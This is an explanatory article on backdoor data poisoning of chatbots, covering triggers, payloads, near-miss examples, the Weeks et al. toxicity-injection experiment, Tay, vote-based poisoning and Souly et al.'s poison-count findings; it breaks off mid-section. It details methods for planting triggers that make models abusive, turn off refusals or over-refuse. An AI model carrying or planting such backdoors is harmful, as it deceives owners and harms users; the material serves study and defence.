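# Backdoor data poisoning in dialogue models: trigger phrases that switch on toxic replies

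## How a chatbot learns its replies and how a trigger is hidden in them

In backdoor data poisoning, an attacker alters or supplies some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves normally until a chosen condition appears in its input. In a dialogue model, or chatbot (a language model that answers messages in a conversation), the condition may be a phrase, a topic or a combination of the two. The triggered behaviour is often an insulting, hateful, threatening or sexually harassing reply. The attack works through the ordinary procedure by which chatbots learn to reply, so it does not require a software bug.

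### Training on contexts and replies

A chatbot starts as a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). At this stage, the model only continues text. If asked for the capital of France, it might carry on with more questions about capitals, an example given in the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, teaches the model to answer the question.

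For a chatbot these examples are conversations cut into pairs. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, describe the usual form: a context $c$, consisting of the last few turns, and the reply $r$ that came next. (A turn here is a single message. Some researchers count a user's message and the answer to it as one turn.) Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers inside it, so as to raise this quantity, summed over all the pairs:

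$$\mathcal{L}(M_\theta, c, r)=\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the reply, $r_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, $|r|$ is the length of the reply, and $M_\theta(\ldots)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $r_t$ given the conversation so far. The formula adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for every token in the recorded reply. Suppose a reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The natural logarithms add up to about −1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the sum rises to about −0.43. The maximum is zero, which a model reaches only if it gives every token a probability of 1.

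This formula rewards imitation and has no term for courtesy, truth or safety. If the recorded reply is an insult, the score goes up when the model makes that insult more probable in that context, just as it would for a kind reply. Developers may filter the data beforehand and train the model further afterwards, but at this step the dataset is the only standard for a good reply.

The formula conditions on the context but does not score the model's predictions of it. Trainers still do this today by masking the user's messages, so those tokens add nothing to the sum. The RLHF Book describes two ways to treat a long conversation: score every reply by the assistant, or score only the last one and keep the earlier replies as context. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with one version trained each way. The version that reasons before answering learns only from final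 replies, so its developers make up to five training samples from a single long conversation to compensate.

Forgetting to mask users' messages during training can make a chatbot toxic without any attacker. *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, a post about this mistake, describes a customer-service model from 2021 that made a sexual remark during a demonstration to a potential customer. Its developer eventually found that a user had once typed the remark. The model had learned to produce users' messages as well as its own replies.

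An attacker can therefore use text in a training pair's context as a cue for the reply the model learns to produce.

A trained chatbot writes a reply one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), all the earlier messages from both sides, and the user's newest message (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Plants the Trigger*). A trigger can be placed in any of these. Because the draws are random, the same conversation can end differently on two runs, which is one reason experiments report rates.

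### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A *backdoor* is a behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only under a chosen condition. The condition is the *trigger*, and the behaviour it switches on is the *payload*.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a mild example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer in the question. In part of the training data, a short, meaningless phrase precedes the question, and the answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. After training, the phrase (the trigger) makes the model agree with the user (the payload). Without the phrase, the model still gets about 88% of test questions right, the same as before, so an owner who tests it in the usual way sees nothing odd.

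An attacker also wants a backdoor to be specific, meaning that the behaviour should appear for the intended trigger and for nothing else. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing defences, includes this in its account of stealth.

Poisoning can also make a chatbot toxic whether or not a trigger appears, which Weeks and colleagues call indiscriminate injection. The usual example is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that the company withdrew from Twitter in 2016 less than a day after its release. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction for machine learning in general, between "availability" poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, and backdoor poisoning, which affects only inputs containing the attacker's pattern. Availability poisoning is much easier to notice because routine performance checks usually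 reveal it.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a finished model to get around the limits on its output. It involves no tampering with training and, as Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patcher*, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The person who writes the prompt does so to get the restricted output. With a backdoor, someone has tampered with the model earlier, and the person who sets it off may be an ordinary user who happens to mention the trigger subject. Gao and colleagues use the term "jailbreak backdoor" for a combination of the two, in which a planted trigger makes the model stop refusing requests.

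*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how this attack works in text classification, where a model sorts texts under labels such as "positive" and "negative". The attacker inserts a trigger into some training texts and changes their labels to a target label. The trained model then gives the target label to texts that contain the trigger and sorts other texts much as a clean model would.

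### Confining the payload to one context

An attacker may want a chatbot to turn abusive when a certain word comes up in conversations about one topic, but stay polite when it comes up elsewhere. A chatbot can learn this from its training data, and we can see how by simple counting.

In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 conversations, and 40 of them contain a harmless placeholder word. Of those 40, 20 are about topic A and end in a toxic reply, while the other 20 are about topic B and end normally. The 960 conversations without the word all end normally, and 180 of them are about topic A.

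The word appears in 40 conversations, 20 of which turn toxic, so a learner that uses only the word can do no better than predict toxicity half the time. Topic A appears in 200 conversations, 20 of which turn toxic, so a learner that uses only the topic predicts toxicity one time in ten. A learner that uses both can separate the cases, because all 20 conversations with the word and topic A turn toxic, while none of the 20 with the word and topic B do.

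This difference affects what the model learns through the training objective. If we treat the choice between a toxic and a normal reply as a single token, we can score every rule for making that choice with the same sum of logarithms.

| What the learner uses | Predicted chance of a toxic reply | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word nor topic | 2% everywhere | −98.0 |
| Topic only | 10% on topic A, 0% elsewhere | −65.0 |
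| Word only | 50% with the word, 0% without it | −27.7 |
| Word and topic | 100% with the word on topic A, 0% otherwise | 0 |

Without the 20 polite conversations about topic B, the word alone predicts the toxic replies perfectly. A model that relies only on the word already has a score of zero, so training doesn't make it sensitive to the topic. Only those 20 conversations taught the model to limit its toxic replies to the full trigger. They are *near-miss examples*, which contain part of the trigger but end in a normal reply, so that the model learns to respond toxically only when the whole trigger is present.

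Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use the term in this sense and built several test models this way, with about equal numbers of triggered and near-miss examples. One of the models adopts a political slant only when the user both claims a federal government job and asks for a position on policy. If only one condition is met, it answers normally. The same idea has other names. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a backdoor with a "negative poison set", meant to make the model respond only when four words appear in one exact order, and Khilar trains on "decoy" phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers.

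Near misses limit a payload only in the cases they cover, though. In the invented data, the word never comes up in a conversation about some topic C. The rule "toxic when the word appears on topic A" and the rule "toxic whenever the word appears, except on topic B" therefore both fit all 1,000 conversations, and both score zero. Only a test on other topics would show which rule a real network ends up closer to. A real network adjusts a great many parameters a little at a time rather than tabulating anything, and training may well stop somewhere between two rows of the table.

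Researchers also commonly repeat the attacked requests without the trigger and pair them with normal replies. Hughes and colleagues include these clean copies so that the model produces the payload only when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves as before. Zhang and colleagues match every triggered conversation with one that makes the same dangerous request without the trigger word and ends in a refusal.

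All this extra material makes the *poisoning rate* slippery. The rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or supplied. For the invented data that gives 4%, since the attacker had to supply the near misses too, but anyone who counts only the conversations with a toxic ending will report 2%. Published figures differ in just this way:

- *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), on text classifiers, divides the number of poisoned samples by the size of the whole training set after poisoning.
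- Zhang and colleagues count only examples that have both the trigger and the harmful reply. Their matched refusals fall outside the rate.
- Haselhorst and colleagues report 10% "backdoor-relevant" data, of which about half, or 5% of the total, carries the full trigger.

So a 5% rate in one paper can involve as much attacker-written text as a 10% rate in another.

### Attack success and false activation

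Every experiment of this kind needs two measurements. The *attack success rate* covers conversations in which the trigger is present:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{triggered test conversations in which the payload appears}}{\text{all triggered test conversations}}$$

The *false activation rate* covers the others, including those with only part of the trigger:

$$\text{false activation rate}=\frac{\text{test conversations without the full trigger in which the payload appears}}{\text{all test conversations without the full trigger}}$$

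Neither the attack success rate nor the false activation rate means much alone. A chatbot that abuses everybody scores near 100% on both, which indicates general poisoning. A chatbot that turns toxic in 60% of triggered conversations and almost never otherwise has a real backdoor, though an unreliable one. Hughes and colleagues therefore test each model with and without its trigger. They also train a matching control on the same data minus the poisoned examples, because a chatbot can pick up toxic habits from ordinary human conversations, and those shouldn't be attributed to the attacker.

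The choice of test conversations affects both numbers. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues study, the chatbot itself has to produce the trigger word in an earlier reply. They compute attack success only over conversations in which it did, so the rate excludes attempts that failed at that step. Researchers also have to decide whether the payload appeared. This is easy when the attacked model is a classifier, because they only need to check whether the label flipped. For free text, they rely on a toxicity classifier (a model that scores text as toxic or not), another language model acting as judge, or a search for set phrases, and any errors in these judgments affect the rate.

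False activation needs more care of the two, because the measured rate depends on the choice of test conversations. If the invented chatbot that learned without near misses now turns toxic whenever the placeholder word appears, its false activation rate is 0% on 950 ordinary conversations without the word, which are the easiest test. On 50 conversations with the word and topic B, the rate is 100%. Pooling the two sets gives 5%.

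Published results need the same caution. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which studies assistants that leak private data when triggered, tested for false activation on 5,000 general-purpose queries per configuration. Across three models, the false activation rate was about 1% for one-word triggers and 0.3% or less for longer ones, while attack success stayed above 94%. This is decent evidence that longer triggers misfire less in everyday use, but much weaker evidence about messages that contain most of a trigger, which near-miss examples are meant to handle.

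### What papers mean by "toxic"

The definitions above allow any payload, and researchers have applied the word "toxic" to quite different ones.

The plainest payload is abuse. Weeks and colleagues define toxic language as any language harmful to a user, and list profanity, bullying, threats of violence, hate speech and sexual harassment as types an attacker could choose. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) uses this kind of payload in a model that continues text rather than conversing. In 3% of the training samples, a three-word phrase appears near the start and a highly toxic sentence follows later. For chatbots, the term *toxic reply* accurately describes only this payload.

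*Harmful compliance* means answering a dangerous request that the model would normally refuse. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) calls such answers toxic too, although the user has asked for them and the wording may be courteous. Gao and colleagues note that the trigger switches off the refusal rather than calling up a set text, so the reply differs for every request.

In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024), the "toxic response" is over-refusal, meaning that the chatbot turns down harmless requests when the trigger is present. This is nearly the opposite of an abusive reply. A classifier built to spot insults would find little to flag in a polite refusal, and a high success rate at triggering refusals is no evidence that the same amount of poisoned data would make a chatbot abusive.

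Harmful advice is even harder to spot from its wording. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) uses psychological counselling as its test case. The trigger is a short Chinese phrase expressing extreme despair, which makes the chatbot steer the conversation towards medication. No single message has to be rude or even strange, and a client in distress could type the trigger without an attacker present.

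## Planting a trigger by talking to a chatbot that learns from its users

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Its engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and some material by professional comedians, and planned for it to keep learning language from the people who talked to it. A few hours later, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the account and encouraged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay tweeted more than 95,000 times in the 16 hours before Microsoft suspended it, and many of those tweets were abusive.

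Learning explains only part of this. Tay would repeat any sentence a user told it to repeat, which requires no training. In a March 2016 article preserved by the AI Incident Database, a reporter who searched Tay's tweets found that many of the nastiest were copied from users. But other offensive tweets answered innocent questions, including one about whether a comedian was an atheist, which suggests that Tay had learned some of what the trolls told it.

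Tay had no backdoor, because the trolls didn't choose a trigger that would make it abusive while leaving it polite the rest of the time. The repeat command came closest to a trigger, but it wasn't secret, and it returned whatever text the user supplied, hateful or friendly.

Weeks and colleagues studied chatbots that learn from their users. They asked whether malicious users could make such a chatbot abusive after one particular word but leave it polite the rest of the time.

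### Why a chatbot would learn from its users' messages

They attacked *dialogue-based learning*, the periodic retraining of a deployed chatbot on its recent conversations with users. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an influential version, the self-feeding chatbot. The method appeals to developers because it saves money. They have to pay for purpose-made conversations, while a deployed chatbot has new ones all day.

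The self-feeding chatbot estimates the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is above 0.5, the user's message becomes the reply in a new training pair, with the conversation before it as the context. If the estimate is lower, the chatbot apologises and asks what it should have said, and the user's answer goes into a separate training set. The developers periodically retrain the chatbot on everything collected.

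The chatbot learns to imitate its users. Hancock and colleagues left its own replies out of the training targets because training on them reinforced its mistakes and made it worse. Imitating users works in small talk because both sides have the same role, so a person's good answer to a remark about the weather would also be a good answer from the chatbot. Hancock and colleagues were unsure whether it would work where the two sides have different roles.

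It also means anyone who can chat with the system can write its training targets. Their own chatbot had some protection because it chose each reply from a fixed list of about 128,000 human-written ones, so a user couldn't have taught it a new insult. A chatbot that composes its replies token by token lacks this protection.

### Linking the trigger to the abuse

Someone who can edit a dataset directly can write both the context and the reply in a training pair. An attacker who works through the chat window writes only the user's side of the conversation and has no control over the retraining. Other users' messages also go into the same dataset.

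Weeks and colleagues get around this with a sequence of three messages. An automated agent posing as a user sends a harmless message containing the trigger word, the chatbot replies normally, and the agent then sends a toxic message. In an example about the weather from their conference slides, the agent includes the trigger when asking whether it can travel today, the chatbot cheerfully says yes, and the agent responds with an insult.

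The chatbot has behaved normally so far. The link between the trigger and the insult forms only later, when the developers prepare the training data. Their software goes through each conversation, takes only the user's messages as replies to learn, and attaches the previous three messages to each as context. For the insult, these are an earlier remark by the chatbot, the harmless message with the trigger, and the chatbot's normal answer. This produces a training pair with the trigger in the context $c$ and the insult as the reply $r$. Training on this pair makes the chatbot more likely to answer the trigger with the insult.

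The developers train only on the users' messages, so the chatbot's polite answer to the trigger is used as context but never as a training target, and it can't act as a counterexample. If they had trained on both sides of the conversation, each planted insult would have come with a polite reply to the same trigger word.

The three-message limit also means that each use of the trigger word affects only one later user message, so that message has to be the toxic one. Because the two sides alternate, the user's next message after the toxic one is four messages after the trigger, and its context no longer includes the trigger.

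Once the developers deploy the retrained model, anyone who talks to it can type the trigger. Weeks and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that bullies people when they express certain political beliefs. In an open forum, where several people talk to the chatbot in one thread, the attacker can also type the trigger so that the others see the abuse.

### The experiment

Weeks and colleagues attacked two chatbots. The first was BART, a general language model with 140 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on DailyDialog, a set of 13,118 conversations from websites for learners of English. The second was the 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had built and trained on conversations selected to show personality, knowledge and empathy.

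Weeks and colleagues used chatbots instead of people to play the ordinary users. A BlenderBot with a billion parameters talked to one victim, BART, and a second copy of the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot talked to the other victim, BlenderBot. Each victim had 24,000 conversations of ten messages, and the user's half of those messages gave 120,000 training pairs. The researchers ran five trials of most experiments, retraining the victim each time on a random 60,000 of those pairs.

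The *injection rate*, the share of conversations in which the attacker planted at least one toxic message, ranged from 1% to 40%. In the backdoor attack, 40% of the messages available to the agent in an attacked conversation were toxic and another 40% contained the trigger. If the agent had all five user-side messages, two were toxic in each attacked conversation. At an injection rate of 10%, about 4% of the training pairs, or 2,400 out of 60,000, would then have a toxic reply.

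The triggers were five single English words, chosen because they were rare in another collection of small talk. Two toxic chatbots generated the abusive messages. One produced fairly varied messages, while the other, trained on less data, repeated itself more. The table gives the average percentage of test inputs that drew a toxic reply, with and without the trigger.

| Victim and type of toxic message | 1% injection: trigger / clean | 10% injection: trigger / clean | 30% injection: trigger / clean |
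|---|---|---|---|
| BART, varied | 0.10 / 0.08 | 74.82 / 1.30 | 89.62 / 3.28 |
| BART, repetitive | 0.38 / 0.02 | 81.56 / 0.16 | 97.02 / 0.30 |
| BlenderBot, varied | 0.34 / 0.00 | 6.48 / 0.34 | 2.18 / 0.36 |
| BlenderBot, repetitive | 7.44 / 0.08 | 70.58 / 0.56 | 99.50 / 0.58 |

With varied messages at an injection rate of 1%, the trigger has essentially no effect on BART. Attack success rises to 48.80% at an injection rate of 5% and 74.82% at 10%, then levels off just below 90%. Weeks and colleagues point out that attacks on text classifiers succeed over 99% of the time at an injection rate of 10%, so the chatbot was harder to backdoor.

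Misfires also increase. At 30%, BART gives a toxic reply to 89.62% of inputs with the trigger and 3.28% of clean inputs, up from none before the attack. If the trigger is a rare word, most of the toxic replies would be misfires. For example, if one input in a thousand contained it, about one reply in a thousand would be abusive because of the trigger and about 33 would be abusive without it. The chatbot's owner would soon notice that something was wrong, though perhaps without discovering the trigger. Repetitive messages work better, with 97.02% attack success and misfires on only 0.30% of clean inputs.

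The results vary widely between trials at the lower injection rates. BlenderBot's average of 7.44% at an injection rate of 1% has a standard deviation of 11.11 points across the five trials, and at 10% the standard deviation is still 14.81 points. Differences between the trigger words may account for some of this variation, but the published averages don't separate the results by trigger word.

Rare trigger words also make the attack easier. If ordinary users almost never type the word, nearly every training context that contains it ends in an insult. A trigger about politics or religion would come up in many ordinary conversations where the next message is usually harmless, and the attacker would have to outweigh those examples. The experiment therefore supports the claim about planted words better than the example of a chatbot that bullies people over their politics.

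### Why repetition worked on BlenderBot

BlenderBot's results depended almost entirely on how repetitive the abusive messages were. At an injection rate of 30%, the model gave toxic replies to 2.18% of triggered inputs when the messages were varied and 99.50% when they were repetitive. More poison didn't help the varied attack, whose success rate peaked at 8.06% with an injection rate of 5% and fell to 2.50% at 20%.

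Weeks and colleagues attribute BlenderBot's resistance to its earlier training on conversations chosen for empathy and other good traits. On this account, the model starts with a strong tendency to answer harmless messages pleasantly, and training on varied insults doesn't overcome it. Repeated insults are much easier to learn. When the same wording follows the trigger again and again, each example reinforces the others, and the model can learn a few abusive replies without learning to be abusive in general.

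How a chatbot chooses its reply may also matter. For the simulated conversations, Weeks and colleagues used sample-and-rank, in which the chatbot generates several candidate replies and keeps the most probable one. If they also used it in the tests, it would have heavily favoured repetitive abuse.

Suppose that, after the trigger, a model assigns a total probability of 60% to insults and 40% to polite replies, which are ten stock answers at 4% each. If the insults are 600 different messages at 0.1% each, a batch of twenty candidates will almost certainly include a stock answer, which will outrank every insult. The chatbot therefore stays polite nearly every time. If the insults are instead ten repeated messages at 6% each, the batch will almost certainly include one of them, which will outrank the stock answers. The chatbot is then abusive nearly every time, although the total probability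 of abuse hasn't changed.

BlenderBot would have been especially prone to this because its simulated users were BlenderBots too. The harmless messages in its retraining data were close to what it would have generated anyway, so varied insults would have had to compete with very probable polite replies. Its perplexity after retraining was 1.79, against 2.71 for BART. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower means more predictable text.)

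Weeks and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it may be wrong. The two victim models differed in so many ways that the experiment can't isolate the effect of empathetic training data. BlenderBot was larger, had different simulated users, and was retrained with different settings. Six passes through 60,000 pairs came to about 45,000 small updates for BART and about 2,800 larger ones for BlenderBot. A proper test would train one model with and without the curated conversations, then attack both versions in the same way.

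Repetition makes poisoned messages easier to catch. Developers often remove duplicates from training data, and a search for frequent phrases would find an insult that keeps appearing after the same word. Weeks and colleagues therefore avoided the extreme case of repeating a single insult, but the messages that worked best on BlenderBot were still the easiest to catch.

### The same abuse without a trigger

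Weeks and colleagues also tried to make the chatbots toxic in general, as the trolls had done with Tay. In this indiscriminate attack, the agent filled all of its turns in an attacked conversation with abuse and used no trigger word.

With the varied toxic chatbot and an injection rate of 10%, BART gave a toxic reply to 3.42% of clean inputs and BlenderBot to 2.66%. At 30%, these rates rose to 21.98% and 7.60%. With the backdoor and an injection rate of 10%, BART gave a toxic reply to 74.82% of triggered inputs, with less than half as much abuse in each attacked conversation.

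The makeup of the training data explains most of the difference. If 100 of 1,000 conversations are attacked, and the agent writes all five user messages in each of those, then the agent's first insult follows a clean context and its other four follow contexts that already contain an insult. The 900 ordinary conversations supply 4,500 clean contexts with harmless replies, so only 100 of the 4,600 clean contexts, or 2.2%, lead to abuse. With 300 attacked conversations, the share is 7.9%. A model that reproduced these proportions would score close to what BlenderBot did. BART's 21.98% is well above them, which suggests that it had become more abusive than its training data.

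In the backdoor data, however, an insult follows almost every context that contains the trigger word, so imitation alone pushes the rate towards 100%. The attacker gets a high rate by concentrating the abuse on contexts that hardly anyone else uses.

The count also gives a reason to expect toxic replies to toxic inputs, since every context containing an insult is followed by another insult. In tests, the poisoned chatbots were much more likely to give toxic replies to toxic inputs than to other inputs. At an injection rate of 30%, BART gave a toxic reply to 60.52% of toxic inputs and BlenderBot to 40.06%. Even at 1%, the figures were 9.58% and 4.64%, up from about 0.6% for both before the attack.

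Weeks and colleagues compared three sources of toxic messages for the indiscriminate attack: random picks from a collection of 1,351 abusive tweets, a chatbot trained to be toxic, and a general language model prompted to be rude. At an injection rate of 30%, the trained chatbot's messages made BART toxic on 21.98% of clean inputs, compared with 1.96% for the prompted model's messages and 1.52% for the tweets. Weeks and colleagues think models learn abuse more easily when it fits the conversation. This is consistent with the poor results of the tweets, which ignore the context. But relevance can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted model's messages answered what the victim had just said and still did badly in this test, yet they were the most effective against BlenderBot on toxic inputs.

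### How far the results carry over to real services

The experiment's biggest limitation, which Weeks and colleagues acknowledge, is that its users were simulated. They were chatbots making polite conversation, whereas people swear, change the subject without warning and type in fragments. An insult stood out sharply from everything else in the data. Real users would already produce some abuse, which could make the planted messages harder to spot but also weaken their link with the trigger. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. Weeks and colleagues used simulation because testing on people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

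BART and BlenderBot are small, old models, with 140 million and 400 million parameters, and neither went through the extensive safety training that chatbots now receive. Developers of a current model might also train it further after it has learned from users' chats, whereas Weeks and colleagues tested theirs right after retraining.

Weeks and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to label every reply. On a test set of Wikipedia comments, 95.8% of the comments it flagged were toxic, but it flagged only 65.9% of the toxic ones. They tuned it to avoid false alarms, so the reported toxicity rates are more likely to be too low than too high. The underestimate is probably small for triggered inputs, because the classifier flagged about 96% of the attackers' own messages, which the poisoned chatbots had learned from. It could be larger for subtler hostility, such as sarcasm or contempt without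 strong language.

Weeks and colleagues also left a step of a real pipeline, selecting good training data, out of their main experiments because retraining worked well without it. Hancock and colleagues used an estimate of the user's satisfaction to decide which messages to learn from, and an insult straight after the chatbot's reply looks a lot like dissatisfaction. When Weeks and colleagues separately tried toxicity filters on the training data, the filters stopped almost all of the backdoor attacks unless the attacker disguised the abuse.

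The experiments also leave out user accounts. They count conversations without recording who held them, so we can't tell how many accounts an attacker would need or how soon a provider would notice. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) addresses this problem for trolls in general. It mainly finds that judging all of a user's messages together works better than judging each message alone, because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), on a later BlenderBot chatbot designed to keep learning after release, describes a plan to filter training data this way. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), on learning from that chatbot's real users, also warns against imitating the toxic ones.

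Such a check would probably catch a single account that ran the backdoor attack, since two out of every five of its messages could be abusive. An attacker could spread the poisoned conversations over many accounts and mix in harmless ones, but this would take more effort. Even without the harmless ones, the attack on 24,000 conversations takes 2,400 poisoned conversations at an injection rate of 10%.

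### From users' words to users' votes

Weeks and colleagues named ChatGPT and Replika as services that were learning from users in 2023. OpenAI said that it used ChatGPT conversations to improve its models. Replika, a companion chatbot, trained on users' conversations to make its replies more personal. However, the attack depends on how conversations enter a model's training, which can't be determined just from knowing that they help to improve the model.

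The three-message sequence works only if the developers train the model to imitate users' messages as replies. That made sense for small talk, but an assistant has a different role from the person asking for help, and developers usually mask the user's messages when they train one. The planted insult would then be part of the context at most, and the model would never learn to produce it. Such an assistant could be retrained on millions of chats without being open to this particular attack.

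Attackers can also influence a chatbot by voting on its replies. Many chatbots let users mark a reply as good or bad, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) states that providers periodically use this feedback to update their models. The paper examines what an attacker could do with only prompts and votes. Such an attacker can't write the text the model learns from, because every reply comes from the model itself.

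To get the model to produce the desired falsehood some of the time, the attacker asks it to choose at random between a true statement and the false one. The attacker then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones. In one test, the falsehood was that an invented animal existed. The study's two open models, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters, gave the planted answer 68% and 47% of the time, respectively. GPT-5, which Hillel and colleagues used only to check that the prompting worked on a stronger model, gave it 43% of the time.

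Most of the experiments then trained on the votes with a method called KTO, which minimises the average of this quantity over all the rated replies:

$$1-\sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,d-z_0\,]\big),\qquad d=\log M_\theta(y\mid x)-\log M_0(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's reply, and $f$ is 1 for a vote in favour and −1 for a vote against. The term $d$ compares the reply's probability under the model being trained, $M_\theta$, with its probability under the original model, $M_0$. It is zero when training starts and positive once the reply has become more probable. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly the votes count, and $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved from $M_0$ overall. A vote in favour therefore makes the reply more probable, and a vote against makes it less so. Neither this formula nor the one for imitating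 replies includes a measure of whether the reply is true.

The attacker needs the model to give the false answer sometimes but not always, because users can't vote for an answer that never appears, and a vote has little effect on one that always does. Asking the model to choose at random makes it give the false answer roughly half the time. Including the target question in the prompt helps the effect carry over to people who later ask that question normally.

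In the standard experiment, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. Before training, Zephyr chose the false statement about the invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had included the target question. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%, and it was still 73% when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

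Those figures come from tests in which the model had to pick one of two answers, and the attack was much weaker on open questions. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions in the standard experiment. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. A different training method, DPO, also weakened the attack. The planted answer gained about 11% in multiple-choice tests and appeared in 5% of open answers.

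Hillel and colleagues describe this as an attack by a single user that changes the model for everyone, since all users get the retrained version. They simulated the votes, though, and didn't test a live service. One person could plausibly cast 200 votes, but a provider might limit any one account's influence or discard odd-looking prompts. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

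The payloads were false claims and insecure code. None of the experiments tried to produce abuse or tested a separate trigger that switched a payload on and off. Abuse would probably be harder to plant with votes, because the attacker would first have to get the model to write it. If the chatbot refuses to insult people, a malicious voter has no insults to reward. The attacker in Weeks and colleagues' study avoided this problem by typing the insult directly.

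Security researchers still consider learning from users a vulnerability. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that attackers could gradually shift a model's behaviour by manipulating the feedback that laboratories collect, without access to any internal system, but it presents this as a possibility, not an experimental result. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that models updating themselves on a user's messages during a chat can become more likely to comply with harmful requests, but this change involves no trigger and disappears when the session ends.

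For a large provider, the risk depends on details that a general statement about training on chats does not give. A planted insult can become a lasting backdoor only if the provider trains the model to reply with users' own words, and the insult gets past the filters and any later safety training. If the provider learns only from votes, the attacker first has to get the model to produce the abuse.

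## How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested simple backdoors and found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the data. Weeks and colleagues had given the size of their attack as a share of all conversations. If the share determined whether an attack worked, an attacker would have to plant ten times as much abuse on a service with ten times the traffic, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison because they train on the most text.

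### Gibberish in pretraining

They began with pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to continue text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, so they trained the largest model on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, and the smallest run used 6 billion tokens.

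Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and a gibberish payload of several hundred random tokens. Three runs of every combination produced 72 models.

Gibberish is a useful target behavior because researchers can measure it before a model has learned to chat. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Random text has high perplexity, and text with an increase of 50 was already visibly worse.

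The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250 or 500, and in those cases the increase had passed 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack got no weaker even though this share fell more than twentyfold. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts with its summary showing that at 250 documents the smallest model ended with the smallest increase, about 240 compared with 400 or more for the others.

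The timing is consistent with this too. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared after a model had read roughly 100 to 250 of them, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

Souly and colleagues then tried a payload that requires the model to keep writing coherently. They taught a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. More poisoned examples were necessary when each poisoned batch contained more of them (a batch is the group of examples used for a single update of the parameters). They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

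### Harmful compliance in chat models

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to dialogue. Souly and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The poisoned examples trained the models to comply with a dangerous request when it was followed by a trigger phrase of three Latin-sounding words.

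The training data mixed three kinds of question and answer:

- harmless requests with ordinary answers
- dangerous requests without the trigger, which the model refuses
- dangerous requests with the trigger, which the model answers

Only the last kind counts as poisoned, and there were always as many refusals as poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained for a single pass. Another language model judged whether each reply complied.

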